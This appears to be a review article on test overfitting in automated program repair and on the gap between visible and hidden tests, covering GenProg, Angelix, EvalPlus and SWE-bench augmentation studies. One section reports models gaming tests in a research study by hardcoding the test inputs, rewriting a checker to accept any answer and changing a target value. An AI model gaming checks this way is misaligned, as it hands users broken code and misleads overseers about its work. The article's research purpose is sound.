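# Overfitting to visible tests in iterative code repair, and the gap to hidden tests

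## What does it mean for repaired code to overfit its tests?

Automated program repair is the use of software to correct faults in other software. Large language models now often do this work. The model reads the faulty code, proposes a change, receives the results of a set of tests, and tries again if any fail. Test overfitting occurs when the repaired code passes the tests the model could work against but fails other tests of the same intended behaviour. Researchers described the problem in 2015, for repair tools that predate language models. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) studied it in language models that fix bugs in large open-source projects, in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*.

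### Why a test suite is only a sample

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models learn to cheat on tests, includes two tests for a function that should return the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. The test inputs are 3 and 7, and the correct answer for both is 1 because they are prime. A function that always returns 1 therefore passes both tests, but it is wrong on 15, where the answer is 5. One of the models in the study wrote this function.

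A test suite is a finite collection of such tests, but the inputs a program may receive are practically endless. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds per multiplication would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample, and may miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

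Test suites written by a project's own developers can also miss incorrect fixes. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of bug fixes by Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5 models, reports that patches (sets of code changes) often pass every developer-written test but still differ from the intended behavior.

### How a repair loop runs

A repair loop is simple in outline:

1. The model reads a description of the fault and the existing code, and writes a patch.
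2. An ordinary program runs the patched code on the tests.
3. If every test passes, the loop stops and hands over the code.
4. If a test fails, the loop sends the failure back to the model, usually with the input, the expected result and the actual one. The model revises the code, and the loop returns to step 2.
5. If the tests still fail after a fixed number of rounds, the loop gives up.

The stopping rule depends only on the tests, so the loop stops once they pass, even if the code is wrong on some input that no test tries.

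Real systems add parts to this outline. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues built, Agentless writes the first patch, and e-Otter++ writes a test from the bug report, since most open bug reports arrive without one. The loop runs this test on the old and patched code, and stops as soon as the test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code. Otherwise, a language model critic reads the logs of both runs and chooses whether to rewrite the code or the test. The loop then scores the new pair of code and test, giving equal weight to whether the test fails on the old code, whether it passes on the new code, and how many of the changed lines it runs. The loop keeps the new pair only if its score is higher, and runs for at most 15 rounds.

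Running tests during repair is common. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined 80 repair systems with results submitted to SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. Most of them run a project's existing tests on each candidate patch, and some feed the results back to the model for another attempt.

### Visible, hidden and augmented tests

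Visible tests are those whose results the model can use while it writes or repairs code. The model can often read their text too, but a test still counts as visible if the model sees only "pass" or "fail", because that feedback pushes the code towards the test. Evaluators keep hidden tests from the model and run them only to score the finished code. SWE-bench takes its hidden tests from the change that the project's developers made to resolve the issue. It also runs regression tests to check that behaviour that worked before the change hasn't broken.

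Researchers build an augmented test suite by adding many tests to an existing benchmark suite. They commonly get the expected answers by running a reference solution, a program they assume is correct. Running the larger suite on programs that passed the original one shows how many passed only because the original tested too little.

Hidden tests also cover only a finite sample of a program's behavior. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests per task, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a program with no gap between the two suites may still be wrong somewhere that neither suite tests. Good code can also look overfitted if it fails a hidden test that checks for something the task description never mentioned. To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues write hidden tests that only combine features the description already requires, and they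 supply a reference solution for each task that passes both suites.

### What is overfitted

The word "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where it describes a model whose weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, fit the accidents of the training examples so closely that the model does worse on new ones. In a repair loop, the program becomes too narrow. The program corresponds to the model in the original meaning, the visible tests to the training examples, and the hidden tests to the held-out data. The weights of the model doing the repair do not change during the loop, and Ahmed and colleagues used finished models without further training.

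An overfitted program is a fault in one piece of code, which a reader can find and correct, and the model starts on the next bug unchanged. Khalifa and colleagues instead rewarded models for passing tests during training, which changed the weights, and some models picked up a habit of cheating that carried over to other coding tasks. The code from the two processes can look alike, so one can't always tell from a failure which process produced it.

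### An example from Django

One bug in the study by Ahmed and colleagues shows the whole sequence. Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, includes administration pages that display the records in a site's database. Some records hold JSON, a text format for structured data that requires double quotation marks. In January 2020, the user Gagaro reported in *JSONField are not properly displayed in admin when they are readonly* (2020) that the pages displayed such a record as `{'foo': 'bar'}` instead of the valid `{"foo": "bar"}`. Gagaro suggested calling the JSON field's own `prepare_value` method and advised against calling Python's general converter, `json.dumps`, directly, because the input may be invalid. SWE-bench labels the bug 12308, after the number of the developers' proposed fix.

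The first patch did what Gagaro had suggested. It failed the generated test, which checked whether a single dictionary (Python's term for a set of labelled values), `{"foo": "bar"}`, was displayed with double quotation marks. The loop then produced a revised patch that calls `json.dumps` and, if the conversion raises an error, displays the placeholder that Django uses for empty fields. This patch passed the one visible test, and the loop stopped.

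The refined patch failed the hidden test, which checks four values: a dictionary nested inside another, a list, a plain string, and a dictionary whose key is a pair of strings, `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}`. Judging by the code that Ahmed and colleagues print, the patch probably handles the first three correctly and fails on the fourth. JSON does not allow a pair as a key, and Python's converter raises an error on one, which the test code in Python's *Improved error message for JSON unserializible keys* checks for. To pass the hidden test, the page must fall back on showing the value as Python writes it. The refined patch shows the "empty" placeholder instead, so the page would look blank where there is data.

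Django's own code in version 5.0.6 also calls `json.dumps`, so the call itself was not the mistake. Dudnik quotes that code in a later bug report, *Incorrect represent empty list from JSONField in ChangeList*. After an error, Django displays the value and the overfitted patch hides it, a difference of one line. Gagaro had raised the invalid case in the original report, but the only visible test contained a valid dictionary, and the loop did not use the report again once that test passed.

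### Four ways to measure it

Suppose a model repairs 100 programs, and each one either passes or fails each suite as a whole. The numbers here are invented.

| | Pass hidden tests | Fail hidden tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass visible tests | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Fail visible tests | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The visible pass rate is 80% and the hidden pass rate is 70%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The 12 programs in the upper right are the overfitted ones. If the hidden tests are a fair guide to correctness, these are also false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass the visible tests. Two other programs failed a visible test but passed the hidden ones. That can happen when a visible test is mistaken, which is a real possibility if a language model wrote it. These two programs offset two of the 12 overfitted ones, so the difference between the pass rates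 can understate how many programs overfit.

The overfitting rate is the share of visible passes that fail the hidden tests, here 12 of 80, or 15%. It measures how likely the code is to be wrong when the loop reports success. Ahmed and colleagues use this measure, and although their text describes dividing by the "total instances", their figures divide by the visible passes (50 of 229 in one condition, from a benchmark of 449 tasks). Khalifa and colleagues use the same denominator for their cheating rate, because otherwise a model that failed every visible test would appear never to cheat.

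Another measure is the share of programs failing the hidden tests that still pass the visible ones. Here it is 12 of 30, or 40%. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of measure for repairs to programs that broke, sometimes silently, when the software they depend on changed version. A check on typical inputs accepted 41% of wrong repairs, which does not mean that 41% of accepted repairs were wrong. The count covers every repair that could be assembled from a fixed set of code fragments, so the figure describes the check and does not depend on any model's skill.

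The overfitting rate can change even when the visible tests accept the same share of wrong programs. Suppose a weaker model attempts the same 100 repairs against the same tests, and only 35 of its programs are right, as judged by the hidden tests. The visible tests still accept 40% of the 65 wrong programs, which is 26, along with 34 of the 35 right ones. Of the 60 programs that pass the visible tests, 26 are wrong, so the overfitting rate has risen from 15% to 43% with no change in the tests. A high overfitting rate can therefore come from weak tests, a weak model, or hard tasks, and comparisons between studies need to take all three into account.

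Zhao and colleagues calculate the gap within a single program, as the share of visible tests it passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points. This gives credit for partly working code, which makes sense for something as large as a database or a compiler. It also means their gaps are not on the same scale as the overfitting rates of Ahmed and colleagues.

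### Narrow fixes, recognised inputs and altered tests

Three rather different things can stand behind a visible pass that the code did not deserve, and people often run them together.

A fix can be a genuine attempt at the whole problem and still be too narrow. Khalifa and colleagues show a program meant to add up how long a target stays poisoned when each attack poisons it for a fixed time. The code takes a general approach but miscounts when attacks overlap, and no visible test has overlapping attacks. With attacks at seconds 1 and 2, each lasting two seconds, the correct total is 3, but the program returns 2. The Django patch is a failure of this sort.

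Code can also check for the test inputs. In another example from the same study, a function should compute a sum over a list of numbers. The model's version returns 6 if the list is `[1, 2, 3]`, 14 if it is `[1, 4, 9]`, and 0 otherwise. Those two lists are the inputs in the visible tests. The function that always returns 1 also belongs in this category because the model left a comment in it about overriding the implementation to make the test pass, though it would be harder to classify without that comment.

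The model can also change the tests themselves. Khalifa and colleagues asked models to combine 6, 83, 96 and 10 into an expression equal to 57. One model rewrote the checking function to accept any answer. Another changed the target to 175, a number it could reach. Comparing the files before and after reveals both changes without hidden tests, and making the files read-only would prevent them. Editing a test is not always cheating, though. Ahmed and colleagues' repair loop openly allows it, because a generated test may be wrong instead of the code.

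From here on, test overfitting refers to both narrow fixes and code that recognises the test inputs. In both cases, the tests run unmodified and the program passes them without doing its job. Both kinds of code pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones, so distinguishing them requires reading the code as well as checking pass rates. Khalifa and colleagues had a second language model do this and compared its labels with human ones. Agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

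Authors also use different terms. Khalifa and colleagues use "test-case overfitting" for unintentional overfitting and "reward hacking" for deliberate exploits. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden results "reward hacking", although they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from code that was too narrow.

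## Did automated repair have this problem before language models?

Yes, and it was severe. In 2015, two groups of researchers examined patches from the best-known repair tools of the time, and both found many that passed the tests but were wrong. Those tools used only the faulty program and its tests.

### How GenProg searched for a patch

The most prominent tool was GenProg, which repairs C programs using a method borrowed from biological evolution (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, *GenProg*, 2012). It starts with the faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some tests that pass. It makes many copies of the program and randomly changes a few statements in each, by deleting a statement, inserting another after it, or swapping two. The inserted statements all come from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place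 probably wrote it correctly in another. GenProg changes only statements that the failing test runs, and it mostly avoids those that the passing tests run too.

GenProg then runs each copy on the tests and scores it based on how many it passes. It throws out copies that don't compile or pass no tests, and favours high scorers when choosing which to keep. It recombines the survivors, mutates them again, and repeats until one copy passes every test or time runs out. Finally, it removes any changes that the tests don't require.

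Le Goues and colleagues knew that such a search could go wrong. Their main example is a small web server that an attacker can crash by sending a request with a negative length. One altered version no longer crashes, but only because it ignores every request. To reject that version, they added a test that fetches an ordinary page. This approach protects only the functions that someone has thought to test.

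### Plausible patches and correct patches

GenProg's developers later reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. Two related tools had similar results. RSRepair, which replaced GenProg's evolutionary search with random search, reportedly fixed all 24 bugs its developers selected from those 55. AE, which uses no randomness, fixed 54 of the 105.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches in their paper *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch "plausible" if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and "correct" if it removes the bug. A plausible but incorrect patch is overfitted to the test suite. They also built Kali, a tool that can do little except remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces an "if" to always take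 the same branch, or makes a function return early.

| Tool | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (tried on all 105) | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's drop from 55 to 18 came from faults in the original checking. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts tested only whether the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For the PHP language, the test script was written in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran it on the patched copy of PHP. A patch that crashed PHP could crash the script too, and the harness counted that as a pass.

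The drop from 18 to 2 is ordinary overfitting. Counting individual patches, 105 of GenProg's 110 plausible ones were wrong, an overfitting rate of 95%. Of the 110, 104 amounted to a single deletion or an early exit. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass. In libtiff, the patches for one bug removed a badly written safety check and reopened a hole that could let an attacker run code. Kali did at least as well as the others, which suggests that GenProg's elaborate search gained very little on these bugs.

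Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran it again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely build a correct patch, so once the tests rejected its wrong patches, it usually had no others to offer. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space.

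*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, argues that comparison with the developer's own fix is probably too strict a standard. It describes a patch to the directory server OpenLDAP that removes a faulty loop and, as a side effect, limits request tags to 127. OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so users would never notice the limit. The argument is fair for some deletions, but it doesn't justify the one that reopened a security hole.

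### Two test suites for the same program

Qi and colleagues had to analyse each patch in context to decide whether it was correct. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used a second test suite instead, which let them measure overfitting across thousands of repairs. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework in an introductory course, for which the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

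Each program had two suites of 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote the first from the assignment's requirements. KLEE, a tool that finds inputs that exercise each branch of a program, generated most of the second from a reference solution. Smith and colleagues let the repair tools use the instructor's tests, then scored the patched programs on the second suite. They tried GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) on the 778 program versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. They gave each tool a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests, with 20 random starts each time, for 62,240 attempts per tool.

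GenProg found a patch for 60% of the programs and RSRepair for 57%. Every patch passed all the visible tests. On the hidden tests, the median patched program passed 75% with either tool, and the average was 69% for GenProg and 72% for RSRepair. These hidden-test figures are the share of tests each patched program passed, not the share of patches that overfit.

Programs repaired with a larger part of the instructor's test suite passed more of the hidden tests, though Smith and colleagues caution that none of the relationships they found was strong. The source of the tests also mattered, since the patches did much worse when they swapped the suites, using KLEE's tests for repair and hiding the instructor's.

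The effect of a repair depended on how good the program was to begin with. Programs that were nearly correct before repair usually scored well afterwards, but they had often scored well before it too. Smith and colleagues compared hidden test results before and after repair and found that RSRepair was more likely to damage a program the better it had been. GenProg showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. It broke more than it fixed in programs that had passed fewer than 75% of the visible tests, and fixed roughly as much as it broke in the others. A patch that passed all the visible tests could therefore easily leave a nearly correct program worse than before.

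One student's function for finding the median of three numbers illustrates this. It failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Repairing it against KLEE's six tests, GenProg produced a version that returns the third number in most cases where the first is larger than the second. This version passed all six tests. Only one of them, the input 2, 0, 1, has a first number larger than the second, and there the third number is the median. But given 6, 2, 8, the patched version returns 8, while the student's original correctly returned 6. The original failed one of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version fails two. With a different random start, GenProg found a patch for the same function that gives the right answer for any three numbers. Both patches pass all of KLEE's tests, so chance determined which one GenProg delivered.

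Smith and colleagues also scored the students' own final submissions on the hidden tests. While working, the students could see how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, but not the tests themselves. The students overfitted too, and the difference between their results and the tools' was not statistically significant.

### Repair by constraint solving

GenProg finds changes by trial and error. Another family of tools first works out what a correct change would have to do, then constructs one. Angelix, a leading example, picks a suspicious expression in the program and treats its value as unknown. It runs tests to find which values would make them pass, then uses a constraint solver (software that finds solutions to sets of logical conditions) to build an expression that yields those values.

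The conditions still come from the tests, although this approach sounds more principled. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*. Suppose the tests require an expression to equal 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both "y − x" and "x" satisfy them. Angelix selects whichever is closer to the original code, which is a sensible guess, but the programmer may have meant the other one.

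Le and colleagues tested Angelix, two variants of it with different solvers, and its predecessor SemFix on part of Smith and colleagues' collection of student programs and on Codeflaws. Codeflaws is a set of faulty programming contest entries, with about 3 visible tests and 40 hidden ones per program. Le and colleagues' percentages are overfitting rates, unlike the 75% in Smith and colleagues' study. On the student programs, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches overfitted (75%), as did 86 of SemFix's 99 (87%). On Codeflaws, rates ranged from 54% for Angelix to 87% for one of its variants. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) summarises Le and colleagues' study as finding 73% to 81% overfitting, which matches the four-tool averages of 73% on Codeflaws and 81% on the student programs.

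The number of visible tests mattered less here than it had for GenProg. On the student programs, Angelix's overfitting rate was 84% with a quarter of the instructor's tests and still 75% with all of them. Le and colleagues suggest that the tools overfit partly because they return the first patch that passes every test, without looking for others that might be better.

### Incomplete fixes and newly broken behaviour

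Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, distinguish two ways a patch can fail. In "incomplete fixing", the program still handles some inputs wrongly that it handled wrongly before the repair, and in "regression introduction", the patch breaks some inputs that the program used to handle correctly. A patch can do both. The overfitted Django patch probably introduces a regression, since the old page would have displayed the dictionary with a paired key and the patched page hides it.

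Yu and colleagues looked for both kinds of overfitting in patches by Nopol, a constraint-solving repair tool for Java. Nopol produced patches for 42 of 224 real bugs. Automatically generated tests showed that 26 of the patches were overfitted: 13 fixed the bug only partly and 19 broke behavior that had worked, with 6 doing both. The other 16 passed all the generated tests, but Yu and colleagues read them and found only 2 correct, so 40 of the 42 patches were wrong.

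They then gave the generated tests to Nopol during repair. This reduced the newly broken behaviour in 16 of the 19 patches that had it, and eliminated it in 6. It did almost nothing for incomplete fixes, improving 2 and making 2 worse.

The generator, EvoSuite, takes each test's expected answer from the buggy program's output. Yu and colleagues give the example of an adding function that works except when the first number is 10, when it subtracts. For 5 and 5, EvoSuite records the correct answer, 10, and the test will catch any patch that breaks ordinary addition. For 10 and 8, it records 2 instead of 18, so a correct patch would fail the test. Yu and colleagues discarded a generated test if Nopol could no longer find a patch once they added it, but this removed every bad test for only 4 of the 17 bugs that had any. Even a perfect filter would leave a gap, because it would remove the wrong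 answers for the faulty inputs without supplying the right ones.

Ye and colleagues got around this problem by generating tests from the version that a human developer had fixed. Those tests caught 274 of 381 patches that earlier researchers had judged by hand to be overfitted. The method is useful for scoring repair tools on bugs that have already been fixed, but someone with a new bug doesn't yet have a fixed version to generate tests from.

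### What language models change

The older tools had only the tests to specify what a program should do. A language model repairing an issue in a software repository can also read the bug report, which may rule out a patch that the tests allow. For example, a user who reports that a web server crashes on negative lengths does not want a patch that makes it ignore every request. A language model can also write code that isn't in the existing program, so it should be able to produce many correct patches that GenProg could not.

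The tests are no more complete than before, though. Le Goues and colleagues point out in their retrospective that researchers still use them to judge the newer tools that work from bug reports. A loop that stops at the first passing patch also has the weakness that Le and colleagues identified in Angelix, regardless of what generated the patch.

A written description does not guarantee a general solution either. The students in Smith and colleagues' study had clear requirements for each assignment and had been taught to understand them before writing any code. They still handed in programs that passed the instructor's tests but failed the ones KLEE generated. These students were beginners, so a capable model may make much better use of a description.

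## How far do pass rates fall when test suites are strengthened?

In 2023, an augmented test suite lowered GPT-4's score on a popular set of short Python tasks by 12 percentage points. In 2026, another lowered the scores of 30 leading coding agents (systems in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself) by an average of 15 points on real bugs from open-source projects. The official tests of one programming contest site were more reliable, with about 3% to 4% of the submissions they accepted turning out to be wrong.

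These drops measure how lenient the old tests were. They mostly don't measure the effect of repair, because the models usually wrote their code without seeing the old tests or their results. A repair loop that used the old suite as its visible tests could stop at any wrong program the suite accepts. The drops therefore show how much room the suite leaves for overfitting, but not how often a loop would overfit.

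### How EvalPlus adds tests

HumanEval, a benchmark from 2021, has 164 short Python tasks. Each one gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The original suite has fewer than ten tests per task on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus, and named the result HumanEval+. The tool works in five steps:

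1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and a few existing test inputs, then proposes new inputs that are meant to be difficult, about 30 per task. A language model can respect a condition such as "the text must be a palindrome", which random text would almost never meet.
2. An ordinary program picks one of these inputs and makes a small change that suits its data type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a whole number, for example, or removes, repeats or replaces an item in a list. The changed input joins the pool and may change again later. This produces about 1,000 more inputs per task.
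3. EvalPlus discards inputs that the task rules out, since a correct program may do anything when it receives one. Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions for 83 of the tasks, such as "n must be greater than 0".
4. The reference solution runs on every remaining input, and its outputs become the expected answers.
5. If speed matters, EvalPlus selects a much smaller set of tests that should catch nearly as many wrong programs.

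Expected answers taken from a reference solution are reliable only if that solution is correct. Liu and colleagues rewrote HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, compared the new versions with the originals, and found faults in 18 of the originals (11%). One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. None of HumanEval's own tests had caught this.

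The smaller suite has 16 tests per task. Liu and colleagues also tried each of its test-selection methods separately. By their scores, GPT-4 wrote 20 programs that passed HumanEval but failed HumanEval+. Tests selected to run every branch of the code that the full suite runs caught only 4 of the 20. Tests selected to catch artificial bugs, such as a "<" changed to "≤" in the reference solution, caught 9. Tests selected because they had caught wrong programs by other models caught 16. So a test suite can run all of the code and still miss most of the mistakes, and one model's mistakes are a good guide to another's.

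### Scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+

One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function found and sorted the common elements, but then converted the result to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order. With the small numbers in HumanEval's tests, the set happened to come out sorted. HumanEval+ includes a test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`. The answer should be 1, 6, 8, but standard Python gives the set as 8, 1, 6.

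The table shows the share of tasks that some of the 26 models solved with a single attempt.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 9.1 | 18% |
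| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 4.8 | 14% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 6.1 | 19% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 23% |

The relative drop is calculated in the same way as an overfitting rate, although here the models could not see the old tests. Liu and colleagues' headline figures, reductions of up to 19.3% to 28.9%, are also relative, and they vary with the number of attempts per model. Reading them as percentage points would considerably overstate the effect. InCoder has the largest relative drop in the table but the smallest drop in percentage points, because it solved so few tasks to begin with.

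Some models ranked differently under the stronger tests. WizardCoder had tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval and Phind had trailed it, but both beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+. WizardCoder led by only two tasks, and only when each model gave its single most likely answer. When Liu and colleagues instead drew many random samples from each model, WizardCoder was about 8 points behind ChatGPT on both suites. Phind was ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval+ with either method.

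EvalPlus also strengthened MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks with only three tests each. MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests but covers fewer tasks because, according to the EvalPlus leaderboard, some of the original tasks were badly formed. In an early EvalPlus data file, GPT-4 Turbo's score falls from 83.5% to 70.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's falls by the same 12.8 points. Part of the drop came from errors in MBPP+ itself. In April 2024, EvalPlus removed 21 broken tasks from MBPP+, leaving 378, and told users to expect scores about 4 points higher. Its release notes also list repeated corrections to the reference solutions and input conditions in HumanEval+.

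All these scores are now out of date. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that the best models score 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the benchmarks. Even GPT-4.1, which is no longer a leading model, scored 89.6% on HumanEval+ in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), higher than GPT-4 had scored on the original tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) tested five recent models on 24 HumanEval+ tasks and found bugs in 3% to 12% of their first attempts. Most were simple mistakes, such as a loop that stops one number too early.

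MBPP+ seems less saturated. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists a method built on GPT-4o that scored 98.7% on MBPP and 80.7% on MBPP+. The two benchmarks may not contain the same tasks, so the added tests might not explain the whole 18-point gap. Still, MBPP has three tests per task, and a nearly perfect score on them clearly leaves a lot unchecked. The paired suites are therefore still useful, for instance in studies of repeated sampling, where researchers use one suite to select a program and the other to score it.

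### Checking SWE-bench patches by hand

A HumanEval task requires writing a single function, whereas a SWE-bench task requires changing a large existing project. Each project's developers wrote the hidden tests in SWE-bench to confirm that their own fix worked, not to distinguish every correct fix from every incorrect one.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to count the wrong patches that pass a benchmark's tests. They reviewed patches by hand rather than adding tests. Three of them read 251 patches that had passed every test, all produced by SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running GPT-4, and compared each with the developers' fix. They judged that 78 of the patches (31%) had passed only because the tests were weak: 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the developers' fix. In another 82 cases, the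 issue or its comments already contained the solution, a serious but separate problem for the benchmark.

The paper's best-known result is that the agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, though a later passage gives the lower figure as 5.49%. That drop combines the effects of weak tests and leaked solutions, and the starting figure includes 35 patches that Aleithan and colleagues set aside because the logs did not show every test passing. Without those 35, 251 patches remain, or 10.9% of the benchmark's 2,294 issues. Removing only the 78 patches they attributed to weak tests would leave 173, or 7.5%.

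Judging patches by eye is also risky. A fix can be correct even if it changes a different file from the developers' fix. One patch that Aleithan and colleagues call incorrect probably does the same thing as the developers' version. It lets a program loop through a Django data structure backwards. They object that it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the developers' fix reverses the whole dictionary, but reversing a dictionary in Python returns just the keys. The 31% is best read as a rough estimate from a single agent.

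### UTBoost

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added tests that anyone could run on later patches. Their generator uses GPT-4o to find where a new test belongs in a large project, narrowing from files to functions to lines, and then to write tests in the style of the surrounding code. UTBoost runs the new tests on the developers' fix and on each patch that had passed the old tests. If the two behave differently, two of the researchers read the tests and the patch and decide whether the old tests were inadequate.

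One bug they found was in seaborn, a library for drawing charts. To resolve the issue, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, and the original test removes values from both the x and y columns. IBM's agent wrote a patch that drops missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

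Yu, Zhu and colleagues tested two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks). OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks in Verified for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. UTBoost still found inadequate tests in 26 Verified tasks and 23 Lite tasks. Of the accepted patches for those tasks, 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%) and 170 of 599 in Lite (28.4%) failed the new tests.

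Those percentages cover only the tasks where UTBoost had already found a problem. The 92 patches average about two for each of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard, or 0.4 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. The paper's total of 345 wrongly accepted patches is larger than the sum of these two counts because it also includes patches found when Yu, Zhu and colleagues fixed SWE-bench's software for reading test logs, which had been missing some results.

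With both corrections, 18 of 44 agents changed rank on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. These changes in rank came from very small changes in score. The top Verified agent, from Amazon, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with devlo, which had been second with 54.2%.

### SWE-ABS

A year later, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger drop. Two of the UTBoost researchers worked on the study, which uses a stronger model and attacks the tests more deliberately.

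First, GPT-5 uses the issue, the developers' fix and their tests to write more tests. It then loosens new tests that are tied too closely to the developers' version, such as one that requires the exact wording of an error message. Another program traces which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

Next, a model writes variants of the developers' fix that pass the original tests but are meant to be wrong. A majority of three model judgements decides whether each variant is actually wrong or a correct alternative. GPT-5 then writes a test to catch any wrong variant that passes the new tests, and loosens any test that a correct variant fails.

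Yu, Cao and colleagues ran both the finished tests and UTBoost's tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025.

| Added tests | Tasks where an accepted patch failed | Patches rejected | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 points |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with unfair tests | 206 of 500 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.22 points |
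| SWE-ABS, after correcting those tests | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.56 points |

The leading agent, TRAE with a ByteDance model, fell 16.6 points, from 78.8% to 62.2% (a 21% relative drop), and went from first place to fifth. The second-place agent fell 12 points and moved up to first. All 30 agents changed rank, which is less surprising given that only 2.4 points had separated the top five.

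SWE-ABS's tests rejected 20 times as many patches as UTBoost's, although both were run on the same patches. A small drop in pass rates may therefore only mean that the added tests were weak too. Most of SWE-ABS's effect came from GPT-5's first batch of tests, which lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Of the more elaborate steps, writing tests for lines that had not yet run added about 1 point to the drop, and the flawed variants added about 3.

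The 53 tasks in the table are those where the new tests could reject correct code. Yu, Cao and colleagues found them by inspecting all 500 tasks by hand, then corrected or removed the faulty checks. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that is the share of tasks affected, and the share of correct patches wrongly rejected could be quite different. The more cautious figures, which leave these tasks out, still show an average drop of more than 11 points.

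Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test uses a text password. A new test uses non-text values, such as a whole number, and 25 accepted patches failed it because they did not convert the value to text. The developers' fix does convert it, so the test has some basis. But Yu, Cao and colleagues describe the issue as a request to reorganise the code, and a programmer could reasonably have assumed that passwords were already text.

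Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Yu, Cao and colleagues suggest that agents write such shallow fixes because their training rewards passing tests. These results can't show whether this is true, because the agents did not have the hidden tests and a model can miss an unusual case without having learned to aim at tests. Some of the patches may have overfitted the project's existing tests, which most SWE-bench systems run while they work, but the study doesn't separate those from ordinary mistakes.

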